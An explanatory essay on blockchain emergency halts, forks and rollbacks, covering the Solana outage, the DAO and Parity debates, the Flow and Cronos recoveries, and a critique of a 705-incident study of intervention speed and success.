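Solana halted in February 2024 because of a bug in its validators' software, which translates each program into machine code before running it and stores the result. The *02-06-24 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2024) by Anza, the company that develops the software, explains that the software could fail to recognize that programs of one outdated type had already been translated, and so translate them again in an endless loop. Validators holding more than 95 percent of stake were running the version with this bug. A validator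 on an older version without the bug could include a transaction that used such a program in a block and send the block to the others. Nearly all of them got stuck on that block, and voting stopped. Anza already knew about the bug from an outage on a test network the week before, and was about to release the fix.

### How Solana restarts

Nobody can restart Solana alone. The restart in February 2024 went like this:

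1. The operators agreed on the last good block. They chose the latest one that validators with two thirds of the stake had voted for, in slot 246,464,040. (A slot is one validator's turn to produce a block.) Starting from an earlier block would have erased payments that users had already seen confirmed.
2. They prepared snapshots, which are copies of every account as it stood after that block. If two validators started from different copies, they would immediately disagree again.
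3. Developers released software with the fix, together with final instructions, around 12:34 UTC. The network had stopped at 09:53.
4. Each operator installed the software, loaded a snapshot and waited. Solana's software resumes only once validators with 80 percent of the stake are online and agree on the starting point. This leaves some margin over the two thirds that the network needs, in case a few drop out again. Blocks resumed at 14:55.

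Finding and fixing the bug took about two hours and 40 minutes, and getting enough operators back took almost as long. The fix was nearly ready beforehand, so an unfamiliar bug would probably take longer to fix. Deliberate halts end in much the same way, except that validators know in advance why they are stopping.

### Four deliberate halts

| Chain and date | Trigger | Who agreed | Length | Loss avoided |
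|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | Bridge theft of about 570 million dollars | Validators, at the project's request | About 8 hours | Up to about 460 million |
| Berachain, November 2025 | The Balancer bug in its main exchange | Validators and the foundation | Roughly a day | About 12.8 million |
| Initia, October 2026 | Forged tokens, 2.6 to 2.7 million taken | The team and validators | 10 days | Unknown |
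| Cosmos Hub, November 2026 | A flaw that nobody had exploited | Validators, at Cosmos Labs' request | About 12 hours planned | Unknown |

All four halts suspended every transfer, trade, loan and withdrawal on the chain.

An attacker used a forged proof to make BNB Chain's bridge pay out 2 million BNB, the chain's own coin. The project asked its validators to stop, and only 26 were active at the time. The project estimated that the attacker had moved $100 million to $110 million to other networks by then. The remaining $460 million is an upper limit on what the halt saved, because selling that much BNB quickly would have crashed its price. The chain restarted with software that blocked the attacker's address.

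Berachain's exchange was a copy of Balancer's second version, so it had the rounding bug that attackers used in November 2025. A trading bot's operator ended up with about $12.8 million, claimed to be a white hat and returned the money once the chain was running again. Halting the chain made the return more likely, because it kept the money within reach of Berachain's validators.

Initia is a blockchain with its own group of layer-2 networks. A bug in the system that runs its contracts let an attacker create unbacked tokens. *Initia Froze Its Whole Network After a $2.6 Million Exploit* (Stone, 2026) reports that the network halted at 15:41 UTC on October 23. This was too late to save most of the money. The attacker had already moved about $2.7 million to Ethereum and swapped it for 1,135 ether, according to *Initia Ties $2.7 Million Exploit to MoveVM Script-Cache Flaw* (EconoTimes, 2026).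 Stone reports that the attacker forged 2 million AUSD, a stablecoin, and moved about 1.4 million of it, so the halt may have trapped the other 600,000. It also stopped the attacker from forging more.

On November 30, 2026, Cosmos Labs, which develops the Cosmos Hub's software, asked all validators to shut down because of a critical flaw, and the chain stopped before anyone had lost anything. Figment, a company that runs validators on many networks, set out the plan in a notice included in Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub validator paused during network-wide emergency chain halt* (2026). Cosmos Labs would publish the repaired software once validators with at least 67 percent of voting power had stopped, and the chain would restart eight hours later.

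A third would have been enough to stop the chain. The 67 percent threshold makes sense because publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw is, and with only 34 percent offline, a few operators who came back too early could have restarted the chain on the vulnerable version. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) gives the planned restart as 11:00 UTC on December 1, which implies that the 67 percent had stopped by about 03:00, four hours after the last block. Meanwhile, the exchange Gemini suspended deposits and withdrawals of ATOM, the Hub's coin. The custodian BitGo also warned customers of delays, according to Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub (ATOM) Network Halt* (2026).

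Cosmos developers have repaired flaws without stopping the chain. For *Gaia v25.3.1*, they privately gave the repaired software to validators with more than two thirds of the voting power before announcing it. They withheld the repair's source code until other chains could install it, so the remaining operators had to run a program they couldn't inspect. In 2024 the developers scheduled a repair for a set block and gave operators a six-hour window. The *Security advisory ICS-2024-002 and Gaia v19.2.0 patch retrospective* reports that the "early ⅓ validators" liked that the window covered several time zones.

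A quiet repair avoids downtime, but the chain stays vulnerable until the fix has spread, and each person who hears about the flaw could leak or exploit it. Cosmos Labs had recent reason to worry about this. According to The Hacker News' *Cosmos EVM Flaw Exploited After Cosmos Labs Knew Every Blockchain Running It* (2026), attackers exploited another flaw on six chains after the company had confirmed that every chain using that software was affected. Stopping transfers for twelve hours seems reasonable if the flaw could have let someone steal or forge coins. Cosmos Labs had not said what the flaw was when it stopped the chain, so outsiders had to trust that the halt was necessary.

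### Was Initia's halt proportionate?

Initia is the hardest of the four to judge because the amounts were small. Its October halt ended on November 2. On November 10 the team and validators halted the chain again after a second theft. Harrison (2026), in *Binance Labs-backed Initia hacked again, $3.3M lost in three weeks*, put the combined losses at $3.3 million and noted that this exceeded the money still deposited in Initia's applications. If deposits were about the same in late October, the first halt immobilized roughly as much as the thief had taken, or slightly more.

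The whole amount was at risk, because an attacker who can create unlimited tokens can trade them for everything of value on the chain. Stopping only the bridge would have kept the attacker from moving assets off the chain, but the attacker could still have used the forged tokens to buy honest users' assets on Initia's exchanges. The decision to halt is therefore easy to defend, even though it came late.

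The ten days are harder to defend, although the lost interest was small. If the owners of 3.3 million dollars could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, the wait cost them about 4,500 dollars in total. But a borrower who couldn't add collateral might lose far more than a few days' interest. The calculation also leaves out people who held INIT, Initia's own coin, in their wallets. They couldn't move it on the chain, and the exchanges Upbit and KuCoin had suspended deposits and withdrawals.

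The second halt saved more. An attacker used stolen cloud credentials to fake withdrawal requests from five of Initia's layer-2 networks and sent $3.27 million to addresses the attacker controlled. Of this, $2.16 million was still on Initia when the chain stopped, according to EconoTimes' *Initia Has No Restoration Timeline as $2.16 Million Stays on Paused Network* (2026). The halt was only partly responsible, because the attacker had reached Initia's limit on outgoing transfers, which probably held the money back until the validators stopped the chain. As of November 12, Initia had no date for a restart. The chain had run for only eight days between the two halts, so users had good reason to leave, and some urged the team to shut it down.

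### Loans and prices at restart

A pause can leave repayments open, but a halt stops them along with new loans, liquidations and price updates, while prices on other markets keep moving.

The borrower in the earlier example owes 100 dollars against collateral worth 150. If that collateral is 15 tokens worth 10 dollars each, liquidators on a running chain would step in when the price fell below 8.33 dollars, while the collateral still covered the debt. If the chain instead halts for 12 hours and the price falls to 6 dollars, the collateral is worth only 90 dollars at restart. The borrower can leave the loan unpaid, and the lenders lose 10 dollars.

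When a halted chain restarts, a lending contract uses an old price until its oracle sends a new one, so somebody can borrow more than the collateral is worth. Once the new price arrives, bots can liquidate honest borrowers before they know that the chain is running again, even when their collateral still covers their debts.

The safest order is to update prices first, then run a grace period like the one after a pause, and only then allow new loans. Validators can't easily impose this order because each application has its own contracts, so the applications' developers have to prepare for it. A contract can detect a halt from the gap between its last price update and the newest block's timestamp, then start a grace period automatically. Berachain's team helped by delaying the restart until oracle operators had updated their systems.

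A loan taken out by the thief can make restarting the chain more dangerous. The BNB Chain attacker had deposited about 900,000 of the stolen BNB at Venus, a lending application, and borrowed roughly 150 million dollars in stablecoins against it. Nobody could liquidate the loan during the halt, so a sharp fall in BNB's price in that time could have left Venus's depositors with a large loss.

Deadlines also keep running during a halt, because contracts use the time stamped on each block. An agent's escrow with a one-hour deadline would expire during any of the halts in the two tables. An honest seller could then lose the fee to a refund, as could also happen after a pause of USDC.

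### What a fast halt says about validators

If a phone call can stop a chain within an hour, the chain has few validators or a few validators hold most of the stake. BNB Chain's 26 active validators could coordinate much more easily than hundreds of thousands of independent Ethereum stakers could. When Solana went down in 2024, *Solana's latest outage incites fresh centralization criticism* (Rowe, 2024) reported renewed complaints that the network was too centralized. The outage itself was weak evidence of centralization, since a shared bug can halt any number of validators, but it did show how heavily Solana relied on one version of one program. The five-hour recovery is better evidence, because operators with most of the stake had to follow the same instructions within a few hours.

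Speed is still only a rough measure, because a halt may be slow because nobody noticed the theft, or fast because validators had prepared well. For example, one upgrade proposal for the Cosmos Hub, published by the validator operator Polkachu, told validators to stop immediately if they ran into serious problems and to coordinate in a particular Discord channel. A more direct test is to count how many operators it takes to hold a third of the stake.

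Even that count can miss some concentration, because the same companies run validators on many chains. Figment's incident history on Pingoru shows that it paused its validators on another network, Injective, three weeks before it stopped on the Cosmos Hub. In both cases it stopped because the organization behind the chain asked it to, which on Injective was the Injective Foundation. If most large operators respond this way, that organization has something close to the power to halt the chain, whatever share of the votes it holds itself.

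## Forks and rollbacks that change the record

If a blockchain is halted after a theft, the thief can still spend the stolen money when the chain restarts unless the people who run the network also change the record. They can do this with a rollback, which also erases everyone else's transactions since the theft, or with an irregular state change, which keeps all the blocks and edits chosen balances.

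To make a state change, developers write an instruction into the network's software, such as "at block 1,000, move 10 coins from this address to that one", and the software carries it out without the owner's signature.

Suppose Alice has 10 coins and Bob has 5. A thief takes Alice's coins, and an hour later Bob pays Carol 5 coins for a bicycle.

| | Alice | Thief | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
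| Before the theft | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After the theft and Bob's payment | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| After a rollback | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After an irregular state change | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Alice gets her money back with either a rollback or a state change. The rollback also gives Bob his 5 coins back, although he already has the bicycle. The state change leaves Carol's payment alone, but somebody has to decide which balances to edit. That gets difficult if the thief has already traded the coins for other tokens. A rollback undoes those trades too.

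Operators who reject the change can keep using the old record, so either method can split a chain in two. That happened to Ethereum in 2016, after the theft from The DAO. Ethereum's response was an irregular state change, though people often call it a rollback.

### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum and let its members vote on what to fund. It raised more than 150 million dollars in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Members could leave by calling a function named "split", which moved their share into a new fund called a "child DAO".

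On June 17, an attacker used this function to take about 3.6 million ether. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker had called the function again from inside the first call. The contract sent ether before updating the member's balance, so each new call paid out the old balance again. A member with 100 ether who nested 20 calls could leave with 2,000. Bitcoin Magazine's *Ethereum’s DAO Forking Crisis* put the loss at about a third of the fund and some 4 percent of all ether. Someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter calling the flaw a "feature" and the ether "rightfully claimed".

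The attacker could not spend the ether yet because a child DAO had to wait about 27 days before paying anything out, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond. White hats used the same flaw to move the remaining ether, originally worth around 100 million dollars, into a fund of their own, according to Hacking Distributed (2016).

Buterin's post also described a proposal for a soft fork, "with NO ROLLBACK". A soft fork only tightens the rules, so older software still accepts the new blocks and a majority of miners can impose it. Under this one, miners would refuse any transaction that lowered the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* how miners could vote on it through the limit on computation per block, which they already controlled. Supporters would lower the limit from 4.7 million units, and the freeze would begin if the limit was 4 million or less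 at block 1,800,000. The freeze would also have trapped the funds of members who had split off honestly, so the developers planned to exempt them in a later update.

Researchers found a flaw in the soft fork two days before it was expected to start. Because one contract can call another midway, miners would have had to run a transaction to find out whether it took money from The DAO. If it did, they would have had to discard it without collecting a fee, although miners normally earn a fee even when a transaction fails. An attacker could therefore have kept miners busy for free by sending them long computations that ended with a call taking money from The DAO. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, suggested voting against the soft fork until developers found a better solution, since nobody could withdraw the ether before July 14.

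Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argues that the problem affects any attempt by miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do when run. Sui's validators avoided it in 2025 by screening addresses, which they could check before running anything.

### The hard fork of July 2016

The remaining options were a hard fork or letting the attacker keep the ether. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit behind much of Ethereum's software, Wilcke (2016) said in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one". The foundation chose the default setting of Geth, its main program for running the network, by a coin vote in which each ether counted as one vote. Holders of about 4.5 million ether, roughly 5.5 percent of the supply, took part, and about 87 percent of the votes favored the fork.

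The low turnout made the vote a weak mandate. It did not bind anyone, because operators could change the default setting, but defaults matter when people have only a few days to decide.

The fork worked in three steps:

1. At block 1,880,000, the developers fixed a list of accounts, which included The DAO and its children.
2. At block 1,920,000, on July 20, the software moved all the ether in those accounts to a new refund contract.
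3. Members could then hand in their DAO tokens and receive 1 ether for every 100.

Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that the DAO fork moved about 12 million ether, including the money that white hats had rescued, and that roughly 85 percent of miners followed it. By the time of that post, DAO members had already received about 4.5 million ether. The fork changed no one else's payments, whereas a rollback on the same day would have erased 33 days of them. In the Ethereum Foundation's current technical specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* describes the fork as a transfer from a list of accounts.

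A minority kept mining the old chain, which they named Ethereum Classic. The attacker still owned the stolen ether on that chain. According to *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains, and the foundation chose to work on the forked one.

The two chains accepted the same signed transactions, which made either one dangerous to use. Someone who sold 10 ether on Ethereum Classic could also lose 10 ether on Ethereum if the buyer copied the signed payment there. Buterin advised people to separate their holdings with a special contract before using either chain.

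### Was the fork right?

Supporters of the fork argued that the owners of the money were known, the ether was still in place and the fork took nothing from anyone outside The DAO. Williams (2016), in the online petition *Hard fork Ethereum to revert the hack of The DAO*, reported "widespread support" among leading Ethereum figures three days after the theft. Even the founders of Ethereum Classic, who opposed the fork, admitted in their declaration of independence that "at first glance" a rescue had "felt right".

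They objected that Ethereum's founders had advertised applications that run "exactly as programmed", and that the fork broke this promise. They also thought the fork damaged ether as money, because "the alleged attacker's ETH was no longer as good as your ETH". They asked who could say what was right and wrong in a worldwide community without shared laws or customs. Their rule was "Code is law". They would accept forks that repaired or improved the network itself, but none that changed who owned what.

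Alex Van de Sande, who worked on Ethereum, also wished to avoid the fork. In IBTimes UK's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, he said he did not want a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority can arbitrarily take property". He had hoped that such a fork was technically impossible, but the debate convinced him that it would always be possible, whether or not Ethereum went through with this one. This is also a problem for the founders of Ethereum Classic, because their chain keeps its record only as long as its miners and users keep refusing to change it.

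The opponents' strongest worry was that one rescue would lead to many. That hasn't happened on Ethereum so far, and the first large test came within 16 months.

### The frozen Parity wallets

The company Parity offered a multisig wallet that kept most of its code in one shared contract, called a library. As OpenZeppelin explains, each wallet was a thin contract that passed its calls to the library. USDC uses a similar proxy design, but no administrator could point the Parity wallets to a new library. In November 2017, a pseudonymous user triggered the library's self-destruct function, apparently by accident. The wallets still held 513,774 ether but no longer had the code to send it.

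In April 2018, Afri Schoedon of Parity proposed *EIP-999*, a hard fork that would restore the library using a version that nobody could take over or destroy. The fork would have made the owners' keys work again without changing any balances.

Nick Johnson, an Ethereum core developer, gave three conditions for a rescue in CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*. The cost should be low compared with the amount at stake, it should be clear who owns the money, and the money should be definitively stuck. Johnson thought the Parity wallets met all three, but he expected the proposal to fail because so many people opposed it.

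One critic on the proposal's forum page compared rescues to court cases, which set precedents for later ones. Another warned that anybody with the power to pick winners and losers would attract bribes, and that Parity had a lot to gain. People who had lost ether through their own mistakes asked why nobody was proposing a fork for them. Others blamed Parity for not getting an outside audit before changing code that held hundreds of millions of dollars. A supporter replied that fixing an obvious failure was a ["social duty"](*EIP-999*) for anyone able to do it.

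An earlier proposal, EIP-867, would have created a general procedure for rescues. Schoedon complained that people had first rejected EIP-867 because rescues should be rare exceptions, and were now rejecting EIP-999 because it helped only a few. One critic replied that different people had made the two objections. If 40 percent want no rescues, 30 percent want only a general procedure and 30 percent want only the single exception in EIP-999, then 60 percent favor some kind of rescue, but each proposal gets 30 percent support.

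In July 2018, Schoedon tried to have EIP-999 marked as accepted because he saw no technical objections. Opponents responded by asking for it to be marked as rejected, according to Cryptonewz (2018). Parity said in a statement that it had "no intention to split the Ethereum chain" (Brave New Coin, *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH*). Ethereum's developers never adopted the proposal.

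It is hard to find a principle that justifies both the DAO fork and the refusal to help Parity's users. Johnson's conditions support the opposite decisions, because the DAO fork did harm by splitting the chain, and the attacker's ether was stuck for only a few weeks. Asking who would lose does not help either, since the DAO fork took ether from someone who claimed to own it, while EIP-999 would have taken ether from nobody.

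The practical differences are clearer. The DAO fork moved more than a tenth of all ether, while the Parity wallets held about half a percent. More than half of the ether in those wallets belonged to a single organization, the Web3 Foundation. Only the DAO's members faced a deadline. By 2018, people had also seen a fork split the chain. Allowing a fork only when a loss threatens the whole network would turn the difference in size into a principle. One critic in the *EIP-999* discussion objected to this "too big to fail" policy, which leaves people with small losses to bear them alone.

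### Gnosis Chain's fork

Gnosis Chain made an irregular state change in December 2025 to recover $9.4 million that the Balancer attacker had left there. An emergency soft fork had already frozen the money, according to The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*. On December 12, Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, announced a hard fork for December 22 and said he hoped to return the money by Christmas.

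Schommers warned that nodes that did not follow the majority "will get penalized". In 2016, a miner who disagreed with the DAO fork could keep mining the old chain and sell the coins. A Gnosis Chain validator who stays on the old chain loses part of their deposit. High participation in a Gnosis Chain fork is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than high participation in the DAO fork was.

The Defiant described the plan as rewriting the chain's recent history. Schommers replied that the changes "do not affect chain history" and so left immutability intact. He was right about the history, because every old block stayed in place. But the founders of Ethereum Classic used "immutability" more broadly, to mean that balances can move only under the existing rules, and Gnosis Chain's fork violated that principle.

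Lefteris Karapetsas, who founded the portfolio tracker Rotki, supported the fork and wrote that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". A commenter called TheVoidFreak would accept it only with strict rules for future cases. Ignas, a pseudonymous crypto writer, thought the soft fork had already done the damage. That seems fair, since freezing the attacker's money also required validators to override the ordinary rules.

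### Why bridges and exchanges make rollbacks costly

A rollback can change only one chain. Suppose a user sends 100 dollars from a small chain to Ethereum through a bridge, and the small chain's validators then roll that chain back to a point before the deposit. The deposit disappears from the record, so the user has the 100 dollars on the small chain again. But the bridge has already paid out 100 dollars on Ethereum. The user now has 200 dollars, and the bridge has lost 100 dollars.

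If a user moved 100 dollars the other way, from Ethereum to the small chain, the rollback erases the claim on the small chain while the dollars stay locked on Ethereum. The user then has to ask the bridge's operator for help. Rollbacks can also cost exchanges money. A customer may have deposited tokens, sold them and withdrawn the dollars before the rollback returns the tokens to the customer's own wallet.

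These problems led Flow, a blockchain for games and collectibles, to abandon a planned rollback in December 2025. An attacker had copied tokens to make almost 88 billion counterfeit FLOW, the chain's own coin. According to Flow (2026), the validators halted the chain about six hours after the attack began, by which time around $3.9 million had left through bridges. Squiffs, in *Flow Back Online After Token Drops 40% on $4M Exploit*, reports that Flow at first planned to roll back the chain. Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of the bridge deBridge, warned that a rollback "will likely cause financial damage far exceeding the impact of the original exploit".

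Flow's post-mortem lists the rollback as only one of several options. But Flow promised to distinguish more clearly in future between proposals and final decisions, which suggests that its partners had understood the rollback as decided. The 3.9 million dollars were already on other networks, so Squiffs's claim that a rollback would have left them intact can't be right for the ecosystem as a whole. The rollback would have moved the loss to the bridges and the people who supplied their funds, so Smirnov had a direct interest in stopping it.

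After talking to exchanges and bridge operators, Flow kept all legitimate transactions and targeted the counterfeit tokens instead. It restarted on December 29 with 1,060 accounts restricted, fewer than 0.01 percent of the total. Validators then gave a council temporary power to remove counterfeit tokens from these accounts and destroy them. The part of the network that runs Ethereum-style contracts did not fully reopen until January 2.

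Most of the restricted accounts belonged to people who had received counterfeit tokens by trading on an exchange, and few belonged to the attacker. The first list was longer, with about 1,500 addresses. Many owners regained access within a day of the restart. Losing access harmed them, but a rollback would have erased six hours of transactions for everybody.

### The Cronos rollback

Cronos chose a rollback on August 30, 2026, after an attacker drove up the price of TONIC, a thinly traded token, and used it as collateral to borrow from Tectonic, the chain's largest lending application. According to the post-mortem, the loans totaled 120.4 million dollars and 9.19 million left the chain, both well above early estimates (The Block, *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback*, 2026).

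The team noticed the attack after 36 minutes, but the validators did not halt the chain until more than an hour later. Bitquery (2026) found that the last batch of stolen money had crossed the bridge to Ethereum 83 seconds before the halt. The validators then rolled the chain back to the last block before the attack, discarding 10,961 blocks, or 1 hour and 54 minutes of transactions. This reversed about $111.2 million of the loans. The chain was running again about 11 hours after the attack began.

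Cronos Network (2026) called this a "validator-consensus emergency action". White notes that the consensus was easy to reach because Cronos has relatively few validators and the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them.

Companies that read the ledger had to redo their work. Tatum, which gives developers access to blockchain data, had to replay everything after the last good block because its records no longer matched the chain. More than a week after the rollback, Cronos was still helping exchanges and bridges correct their books. Cronos has not published an estimate of honest users' losses.

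Cronos defended the rollback by saying that a restart without it would have left the borrowed assets in the attacker's control. But the validators could instead have blocked the attacker's addresses, restarted the chain and moved the assets back with an irregular state change, as Gnosis Chain and Flow had done.

The rollback had the advantage of restoring at once all the assets the attacker had taken from nine markets, without anyone having to trace each token. It was also fast, whereas Flow took six days to reopen fully and Gnosis Chain's users waited about seven weeks. With 111 million dollars at risk and less than two hours of transactions to erase, the choice was defensible. It would have been much harder to defend after a day, because each hour adds more payments, trades and bridge transfers to sort out.

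### Forks after a cryptographic break

A thief who could work out other people's private keys would be much harder to stop. The thief's signatures would be as valid as the owners', so the ledger would not show which payments were thefts. A rollback alone would be useless, because the thief could sign the same payments again. The network would first have to stop accepting the old kind of signature.

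On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency and other government bodies warned that AI models' new mathematical abilities had "real implications" for digital security. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. After the December 2 warning, Roberts (2026) reported in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* that there was no evidence anyone had broken Bitcoin's encryption.

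The public response so far has been to speed up upgrades rather than propose rollbacks or transfers of coins. Nine Bitcoin developers promised draft proposals for safer signatures by the end of January 2027, according to CoinLab's *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures top priority* (2026). A draft is a much earlier stage than a finished feature, and past changes to Bitcoin took months or years of argument, though Roberts (2026), in *Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet*, describes the proposals as new features due by that date. Buterin has warned that the cryptography used by Ethereum's validators is "no longer comfortably safe" and is working with others on an upgrade.

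The most drastic idea under discussion is to freeze old bitcoin. About 6 million coins, including those of Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, sit in wallets whose public keys are visible, which makes them easier to attack. Some leading figures want a fork that would set a deadline for owners to move these coins and freeze any that remain after it. Opponents call this confiscation, and they have a point, because the owners have done nothing wrong and some may be unable to move their coins in time. But without a freeze, thieves might take the coins and sell them, which would also hurt every other holder.

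The idea is older than the December warnings. DL News reported on an earlier proposal to bar transfers to and from vulnerable wallets after a set date. *Algorithm Agility for Bitcoin*, a post on the developers' mailing list, suggests adding a second, very secure type of signature for "emergency migrations only", so that owners could prepare in advance to move their coins. According to *Bitcoin developers are mostly not concerned about quantum risk*, the developer Pieter Wuille argued in February 2025 that if machines able to break the signatures become a reality, Bitcoin would need to have disabled the vulnerable schemes beforehand. On that view, an emergency fork after the first thefts would come too late.

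Buterin outlined such a late fork for Ethereum in a research forum in 2024. The network would roll back to the point where large-scale theft began, disable ordinary signatures and let owners prove in a different way that an account was theirs. The new proof would keep the thief from repeating the thefts, but bridges and exchanges would still have to sort out every transfer that the rollback erased, and Ethereum has far more transfers than Cronos.

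## What the record of interventions shows about speed, reach and success

Emergency interventions have taken from about 20 minutes at Balancer to seven weeks on Gnosis Chain. A few famous cases aren't enough to tell how often interventions work, so Elem and Talmon, who devised the categories of scope and authority, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. Their paper, published in February 2026, also includes a formula for deciding who should hold emergency powers.

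### The cost of being able to intervene

The formula gives the expected cost of an emergency arrangement, m:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

The first term is a standing cost. If a few people can stop a contract, users may trust it less and pay less for its token, even in years when nobody uses that power. For each type of event, h, such as a bridge theft, the sum multiplies the event's probability by the damage it does before someone contains it, plus the disruption the intervention causes.

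In this example with invented numbers, a lending application has a 10 percent chance of being attacked next year. Stopping the application would cost bystanders 1 million dollars, whoever stops it. All costs are in millions of dollars.

| Who can act | Standing cost | Time to contain | Total if the thief takes 0.1 an hour | Total at 10 an hour | Total at 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder | 4 | 30 minutes | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
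| Council | 1.5 | 90 minutes | 1.6 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Vote | 0.2 | 3 days | 1.0 | 72.3 | 720.3 |

If a thief takes 10 million dollars an hour, the loss reaches 15 million before the council acts. Adding 1 million for disruption and multiplying the sum by 10 percent gives 1.6 million, and the standing cost of 1.5 million brings the total to 3.1 million. A vote costs the least when funds drain slowly, and a keyholder costs the least once losses exceed 25 million an hour.

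The bottom right figure shows a flaw in the formula, which doesn't cap losses at the amount the application holds. Three days at 100 million dollars an hour is 7.2 billion, far more than most applications hold. If this one holds 200 million and a thief takes 1 billion an hour, the money is gone in 12 minutes, before even the keyholder acts. With losses capped at 200 million, the vote is cheapest again, at 20.3 million against 21.6 million for the council and 24.1 million for the keyholder. Without the cap, the keyholder would still come out cheapest. A fast keyholder is worth paying for only if attacks last longer than the keyholder takes to respond.

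The formula also counts disruption only once, however long a pause lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that extending a pause from one hour to three doesn't triple the harm, and that multiplying disruption by containment time would make a pause that needs a three-day vote look 144 times as disruptive as one a keyholder starts in 30 minutes. They are right not to multiply by containment time, which is the wait before the pause starts. But the length of the pause matters, as it did for Initia's users during their ten-day halt. A later version of the disruption term uses the value of one minute's trading, which makes sense only if it is multiplied by the number of minutes the pause lasts.

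### What happened in 52 cases

The 705 incidents cost 78.81 billion dollars in total. Ten collapses that no pause could have prevented, such as those of the Terra stablecoin and the exchange FTX, accounted for 61.80 billion of this. Emergency powers could not have helped in another 94 cases, including phishing and frauds by developers. Someone could have intervened in the remaining 601 incidents, which cost 9.60 billion.

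Someone did intervene in 130 of them. These were about a fifth of the incidents but involved 78 percent of the money. For 52 interventions, Elem and Talmon could verify the timing, authority, scope and outcome:

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Average share of money saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated bodies | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
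| Votes | 5 | Days or weeks | 87.8% |

The study measures intervention times from the first credible alert, so they leave out the time before anyone notices the problem, such as the six days at Ronin, even though the formula needs that time to calculate the damage. According to the study's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework, many of the times are inferred from block timestamps and proposal dates.

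### Why votes look so successful

The slowest group saved the largest share of the money, mainly because the money could not be moved. In three of the five cases (The DAO, Cetus on Sui, and Gnosis Chain), the attacker's funds were already stuck when the community decided what to do. The Sui vote scores 73 percent, roughly the share that validators had frozen days earlier, so the score measures the freeze rather than the vote. The other two cases are VeChain's blocklist and MakerDAO's restriction of its USDC module, which was not a response to a theft. Elem and Talmon label the group a mix of recoveries and hybrids.

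The average success rate for votes is based on only five cases, so one case can change it a lot. An earlier classification, still on Legitimate Intervention Framework, included six cases and put the rate at 73.2 percent. Elem and Talmon later moved two pauses, at the lending projects Aave and Alpha Homora, out of this group because a guardian and a core team had carried them out. The scores add up to about 439 points in both versions, so the case that accounts for the drop from six to five must have scored zero. The new classification seems right, but it raised the success rate for votes by almost 15 percentage points without any new evidence.

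Comparing keyholders with councils isn't fair either. Keyholders are usually the first to respond to an attack, including attacks that are over in one transaction, and the nine council cases may have been easier. On the website, keyholders have a success rate of 67.6 percent in the full set of 130 interventions, which would put them ahead of the councils' 54.4 percent. Elem and Talmon call delegated bodies the "sweet spot" between speed and trust, which may be true, but nine cases are too few to establish it.

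Case selection is another problem. According to the website itself, people document successful interventions more often than failed ones, and choosing the 52 best-documented cases probably makes this bias worse.

### Narrow and broad interventions

Elem and Talmon also compared interventions that affected single accounts or functions with those that stopped a whole application or chain. Narrow interventions saved 43.5 percent of the money on average and broad ones 40.4 percent. The medians were 25.8 and 10.0 percent. Narrow interventions took a median of 90 minutes and broad ones 114.

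If this holds up, guardians can spare bystanders without letting thieves get away with more. But a three-point gap could easily be chance in a sample this small, and the sample shrinks further because single-token interventions belong to neither group. The study used scope as a stand-in for disruption, so the claim that narrow interventions disrupt less is an assumption. Testing it would mean counting disruptions such as failed payments and loans that borrowers couldn't repay.

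Narrow interventions can also fail to contain stolen funds. Sonic froze the Balancer attacker's accounts within two hours, but the freeze blocked only direct transfers. The attacker signed approvals that let an unfrozen address move the tokens, and got 78.5 percent of the funds out.

### Does public approval make emergency powers cheaper?

The study calculates the standing cost by multiplying a token's market value by a discount and by one minus the average sentiment, which runs from −1 to 1. If the token is worth 100 million dollars and the discount is 2 percent, the cost is 2 million dollars when sentiment is neutral, at 0, and 1.6 million when it is 0.2.

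Elem and Talmon measured approval by scoring 271 forum and Twitter posts with a program that looks mainly for positive and negative words. Their formula guarantees that approval lowers the cost, whatever people write, yet they conclude that their data validate this prediction. They did not test whether popular emergency powers reduce a token's price by less. They also did not test their claim that faster arrangements have higher standing costs, because they measured only the speed.

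The posts don't show much approval either. The reported average of +0.028 gives equal weight to ten groups of posts, although one group has 3 posts and others have 50. Counting each post equally gives about +0.007, and both averages are close to neutral. Elem and Talmon caution that the standing cost and the disruption are better treated as aids to thinking than as quantities a developer could measure, and the whole formula is probably best used the same way.

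### A few thefts cause most of the losses

Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 percent of the 9.60 billion dollars. An emergency power that works against the largest thefts could therefore be worth having even if it fails against most small ones.

Elem and Talmon report that losses follow a power law, a formula for distributions with a few enormous values. They cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.001, but in a test of this kind such a low value is evidence against the power law.

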